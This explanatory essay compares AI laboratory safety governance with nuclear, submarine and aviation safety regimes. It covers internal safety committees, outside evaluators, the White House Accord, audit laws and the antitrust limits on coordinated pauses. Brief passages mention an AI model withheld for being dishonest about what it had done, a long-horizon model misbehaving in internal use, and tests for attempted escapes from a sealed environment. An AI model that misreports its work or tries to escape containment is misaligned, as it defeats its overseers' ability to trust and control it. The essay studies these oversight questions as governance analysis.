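The dissent report is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry, as long as its author can criticise colleagues' work bluntly without being penalised later. The proposal also holds the leader of a run accountable for its safety in performance reviews, which changes the rewards in the way Zohar would recommend.

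OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the first documents may fall well short of that. The reviewers are also less independent than SUBSAFE's offices, because they all work for the company and some of them lead research. A single veto is enough to stop a run, which helps, but a chief executive who can replace the reviewers has some influence over how often they use it. In the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praised the plan but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Otherwise a laboratory might take blocked attempts as proof that the system can cope, as NASA did with erosion on the O-rings.

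Nobody knows all the ways a new model can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. A safety case based on the old tests could have looked complete while missing these failures.

The programme also lost one of its leaders soon after the proposal appeared. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases before it fired all three in October.

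### Who can stop a release inside a laboratory?

OpenAI and Anthropic have several bodies that resemble an independent safety authority, with very different powers:

| Body | Who chooses its members | Where it sits | Can it stop a release? | Known to have done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | On that board | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | In management | No, it advises those leaders | No |
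| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its own staff | In management | Yes, since releases under the safety framework have needed the officer's approval | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Outside management | Not directly, but it can elect directors | No |

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, comes closest to the SUBSAFE model. It can order a halt to a release even if management wants to go ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial arm (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), so he has less responsibility for revenue than an ordinary director. His appointment suggests that OpenAI did not want a docile committee, since he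 wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

But the committee belongs to a board whose independence critics doubt. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that Sam Altman's allies had come to fill the board, which has the power to dismiss him. It is also unclear how many decisions reach the committee. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, but wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group and the committee "may" be involved.

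OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model seems to have come from management. In The Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, the head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. The quoted account does not mention the committee. This could be a sign of healthy norms, since managers held the model back without being forced to. But outsiders still don't know what would happen if the committee objected to a release that management wanted.

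OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is weaker. The company's framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, though the board can reverse it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group's leaders rotate after one-year terms. Rotation may bring fresh ideas, but a leader who expects to need a new post next year has a reason not to make enemies. A naval reactor director, with an eight-year term, has less reason to worry about that.

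Reporting lines also matter. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that its research leaders for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all report to the head of safety. If so, their promotions do not depend on a product manager, whatever their team is called.

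Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company applies its safety framework. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024. His seniority means colleagues have to listen to him. However, he also helps lead the research that the framework may slow, whereas SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, separates safety oversight from leadership of the work being overseen.

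The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but has less direct control. Anthropic designed it so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually elect a majority of the board. Those directors could replace a chief executive who ignored safety, but doing so would take far longer than the few days a laboratory usually takes to decide on a launch. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

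Managers may drop a plan they expect a safety committee to reject, so a committee can be useful even if it has never publicly vetoed one. Laboratories could make each committee's influence easier to judge by publishing how often it reviewed a release, asked for changes or delayed one. Even without technical details, these counts would let outsiders distinguish a committee that approved all of its last 50 cases unchanged from one that sent back ten.

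### A test that overruns

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a model on Friday. One test checks whether the model tries to escape a sealed environment, and the plan requires 100 runs without an attempt. On Tuesday morning the team has finished 40, all clean, and it can do ten a day. It will have 70 by the launch and will not reach 100 until Sunday night.

By the formula used earlier for the shuttle, 70 clean runs are compatible with an escape attempt in up to 4.2 per cent of runs, while 100 would lower that limit to 3 per cent. The difference looks small, so a manager in a hurry can easily persuade himself that it does not matter.

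In a laboratory without any of these designs, the tester tells her manager, who is responsible for the Friday launch, that she has not done 30 of the 100 planned runs. He asks whether she has found any problems. She has not, so he reports that the tests have found none. This is true, but nobody above him learns that 30 runs are missing. If she objects, she has to show that the model is dangerous, and the runs that might show it are the ones she has not done. The New York Times reported that the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring met similar pressure from executives. The model comes out on Friday and nothing goes wrong, so the manager plans only 70 runs for the next launch.

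In a laboratory with all the designs, the supervisor starts Tuesday by asking what is unfinished. He knows that his staff describe these conversations in regular interviews and that his own manager reads the results. The tester marks the test incomplete, which she can do without his permission. The safety case now lacks evidence for one of its claims, so the launch stops unless somebody approves an exception.

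The head of product asks for an exception. The request goes to a safety officer who does not report to him, along with a dissent report from someone who noticed that the 30 missing runs include the longest tasks, on which the previous model misbehaved. The officer refuses, but she allows a limited version that cannot run code to go out on Friday, after checking that the rest of the evidence covers it. The team finishes the test on Sunday night, the reviewers read the results on Monday, and the full model comes out on Tuesday.

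All 100 runs are clean. The delay has cost four days of sales, a rival has released a similar model in that time, and as far as anyone can tell the extra runs prevented nothing. The head of product will probably point this out at the next planning meeting. If the managers thank the tester anyway, as carrier officers do after a false alarm, she will probably report the next overrun too. If they complain about the lost sales, the officer may find it easier to grant later exceptions.

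The chief executive could also have overruled the officer on Tuesday, as Griffin overruled his advisers in 2006. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to give her a veto that only the board can lift. Short of that, it could require the chief executive to send the board his reasons in writing before the launch.

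## What can competitors and outside overseers do to hold safety norms in place?

A chief executive can overrule a safety officer the company employs, but has less power over an outside inspector or regulator. Competitors may also restrain one another if an accident at one company would cost them all money. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants for this reason since 1979, and people often suggest a similar system for policing AI laboratories. At Boeing, by contrast, competition with Airbus and a trusting regulator helped bring an unsafe aircraft into service.

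### The accident every utility paid for

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators saw contradictory instrument readings and had not been trained for this combination of faults. They cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor had too much water, and part of its core melted. Barkett and colleagues add that staff had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, which they did not systematically report or analyse.

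The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. Operators there noticed in time to prevent damage, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

The accident caused no known deaths, but it wrecked a reactor and nearly bankrupted its owner. Utilities with clean records also suffered, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped issuing operating licences for months and ordered expensive changes at other plants. If 50 utilities ran equally risky plants, and another meltdown anywhere would close the whole industry, 98 per cent of each utility's risk of being closed by a meltdown would come from plants it did not own.

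The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979 to set standards and inspect every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history named for the utilities' position, Joseph Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation" and presents it as a success.

### Inspections, ratings and embarrassed executives

About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some team members are engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, interviews them and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO also accredits training and sends news of accidents and near misses to other plants. Sharing this news addresses the failure to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse.

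INPO keeps the ratings from the public but discloses them to the industry's chief executives, who must attend the meeting to discuss the evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the system's success more to this private criticism and the executives' involvement than to fines or public embarrassment. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was happening at his company's nuclear station, but less clear about what was happening at two of its coal-fired units.

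The executives who face this criticism also control the institute. A description of INPO published by the NRC lists a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, all from member utilities. They could agree to criticize one another less, but each would then be exposed to the risk from the others' plants.

Insurance gives nuclear utilities another reason not to ignore INPO. The NRC requires them to carry property insurance on their plants, and they mostly buy it from a company they own together. That company requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant costs the public more than that plant's own insurance covers. INPO cannot fine or close a plant, but the NRC can, so a utility that ignores INPO risks harsher treatment from the regulator.

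Confidentiality is the most disputed part of the design. Staff may speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

### Did the institute make plants safer?

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, according to government figures. *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety* (Rogers, 2011) cites the same source for a figure of 90.5 per cent in 2009. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which relate more directly to safety, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s.

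It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there is no comparison group. Other changes may have contributed. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, owners closed some of the worst plants, and in the 1990s electricity markets began to reward companies that kept reactors running. Output was barely higher in 1987 than in 1980, although INPO had been inspecting plants for most of that time. Output is also a poor measure of safety, because a plant can raise it for a while by postponing repairs.

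In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant after a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been criticising the plant for years without much effect. In January 1988, with the reactors still shut, INPO told the company that its corporate culture had to change. The president and chief executive both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

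INPO saw that something was wrong with the company's management before the NRC did. But it got the changes it wanted only after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money, so the case is evidence for combining self-policing with regulation rather than for self-policing alone.

The second case involved Davis-Besse again. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Over a period of years, the acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the coolant. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and had been replacing rust-clogged air filters unusually often, but neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors worked out what was happening.

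The NRC had wanted the plant to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing includes a report on the case by Congress's auditors, who urged the NRC to deal with the resulting problems "more aggressively". It also includes INPO's principles for a strong safety culture.

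Davis-Besse shows a weakness of peer inspection. Inspectors from similar plants are good at spotting a badly run control room, but they may have the same deposits on their own reactors and consider them normal. The regulator should provide a second opinion, but it may have trouble doing so if it works too closely with the industry. The NRC and INPO still prepare some documents together, including the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

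### Utilities had little to lose by helping one another

When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. AI laboratories sell to the same customers, who can switch quickly. An engineer who visits a rival to learn how it tests its models may also learn how it builds them. A laboratory could also use a competitor's bad rating to win business, so each would have a reason to hide its problems from peer inspectors.

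The chemical industry provides some evidence about self-policing among companies that do compete. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, the industry's American trade association created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), found that member companies reduced their pollution more slowly than similar companies outside the programme. Pollution isn't the same as accident risk, and the members may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a shared reputation is not enough to make self-policing work without outside checks.

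### Boeing, Airbus and a regulator that delegated

Competition with Airbus shaped the 737 MAX from the beginning. When Airbus announced the A320neo, a more efficient version of its best-selling aircraft, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and pilots who flew the older version would not need costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required such training.

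The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in certain conditions. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing first intended MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, and the crashes killed 346 people.

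The FAA, as the regulator, was supposed to catch such faults, but Boeing employees acting on its behalf did much of the safety analysis. A congressional investigation later found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, about four in ten respondents who did this work reported possible undue pressure. The survey had revealed a problem before the accidents, though it could not have shown where the fault was.

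Delegation is sometimes reasonable. The FAA had used it for decades, partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became much safer over that time. Knowledge is even more concentrated in AI. As Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the laboratories' lead over outside overseers grows. They recommend evaluators who are funded independently of the laboratories, can get access without a laboratory's permission, and can publish what they find.

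Airbus also had little reason to police Boeing. After the second crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX but left the A320neo flying, so one company's failure did not threaten the other as it did among utilities. It is not yet clear which of these industries AI resembles. One sign that AI companies share a fate came in 2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release. However, the officials were reacting to the models' capabilities, not to one company's carelessness.

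### A forum and a letter

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing the laboratories have to an industry institute. Its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, as INPO's do, and the forum publishes advice. In one report, it explains how outside assessors can confirm that a company's own tests measure the right dangers. Unlike INPO, the forum does not send inspectors into its members' offices or grade them in front of their rivals.

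In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This request was narrower than many headlines implied, as it did not ask any laboratory to slow down at once.

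The letter's signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", a phrase that appears in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The article also reports Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI's involvement could explain why the letter's request was mild. It also meant that staff could sign without fearing their employer, which probably helped the letter gather so many names.

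### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed oversight closer to INPO's inspections. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that each laboratory should give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like its own employees' access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not commit him to any policy.

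By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to the company's internal systems, on terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted information. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

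These terms were better than earlier negotiations suggested, since Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. They are also more open than INPO's, because the public can read at least part of the result. But the evaluators have no power to stop a training run or a release.

METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how redactions can limit an outside review. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that redactions had removed some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic did not suppress the unwelcome conclusion, but readers could not fully check the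 reasoning behind it.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with its assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Now that OpenAI has dismissed Balesni and Korbak, its staff may also avoid talking to evaluators. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access the laboratories had promised, to protect their intellectual property.

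Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. Their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed. He reported in 2009 that they had become too deferential to the banks. Those supervisors at least worked for a public body with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and a non-profit that publishes a harsh report may worry about getting access the following year.

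A company's ability to choose which evaluator's report to publish matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each of three evaluators would independently spot a certain flaw 80 per cent of the time. If the company hires one at random and publishes the report, the public will hear about the flaw 80 per cent of the time. If it can consult all three and publish only the most favourable report, that falls to 51 per cent.

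### The White House Accord and the audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The text in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* also leaves open whether these steps could become law.

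The accord covers companies that had made no such promise before, including xAI and Meta. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he also stressed the competitive pressure on the companies when he said at the event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

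| Arrangement | Who checks | Who learns the result | What happens after a failure | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Each member checks itself | Members, and readers of the forum's reports | No set penalty | Sharing information and publishing advice |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing | Endorsed by two laboratories; the tools do not exist |
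| Anthropic's evaluators | METR, with smaller roles for others | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | Criticism in public | METR at work since October |
| OpenAI's pledge | Assessors that OpenAI chooses | Depends on their contracts | Depends on their contracts | Some access, short of an employee's |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an auditor the company chooses | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that the company fixes it | Unclear how many signatories have an auditor |

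Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed slowing it. Slowing down may still be a good idea, but a leader who persuades everyone to slow down keeps the lead, which is a good reason to let someone else set the pace.

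Amodei no longer relies on voluntary promises. In June he called for compulsory outside tests and a government agency that could block a dangerous model, citing the FAA's inspections as an example to follow, according to The Decoder. The 737 MAX shows that such inspections can fail. He also wanted a safeguard against companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, also proposed speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

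California nearly required yearly outside audits in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. Illinois has since taken up the idea with SB 315, which Anthropic supported. An audit law requires companies to accept outside checks and lets the state act against a company that refuses. As of December 2026, the Illinois law was too new for its audits to have a record of finding problems that laboratories had missed. Its value will depend heavily on who picks the auditors and who can read their reports.

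Congress could also override state law. A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in 2026 would have replaced significant parts of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote in November that federal rules should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the audit. In the earlier example of two racing laboratories, where winning was worth 100 and a disaster meant a loss of 100, a laboratory could gain up to 26.4 by cutting its tests. If an auditor catches the cuts half the time, the penalty must exceed 52.8, more than half the value of winning, to make care always the better choice. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. An agency that can hold back a model, as the NRC held back Peach Bottom's reactors, would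 not need to set a fine.

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Altman has said he is willing to slow down together with OpenAI's rivals, but an agreement to do so could be illegal. The Irish Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic feared antitrust trouble, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Their worry comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which since 1890 has banned agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts are especially strict when competitors agree to produce less, and a joint delay to new models could look like such an agreement. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

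A good safety reason may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Their society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make exceptions. Laboratories would be asking for the same exception if they argued that competition itself makes AI unsafe. They might do better with an agreement on a specific safety standard, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such agreements.

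Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled the case. AI laboratories that met privately to discuss the pace of development could likewise agree to postpone expensive safeguards.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four ways for laboratories to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. These would probably carry different legal risks. In the first, each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure, which is the legally safest option as long as the companies don't coordinate. In the second, the companies agree in advance to pause, which carries the most legal risk. In the third, a single auditor tests every company's models, and all the companies pause if any model fails.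 This is the closest to INPO, but it still depends on an agreement between competitors. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, so the companies don't need an agreement.

Companies may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly petitioning the government. The employees' letter therefore has strong legal support. The government could act sooner under the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the president would first have to find a threat to national defence that such an agreement could address.
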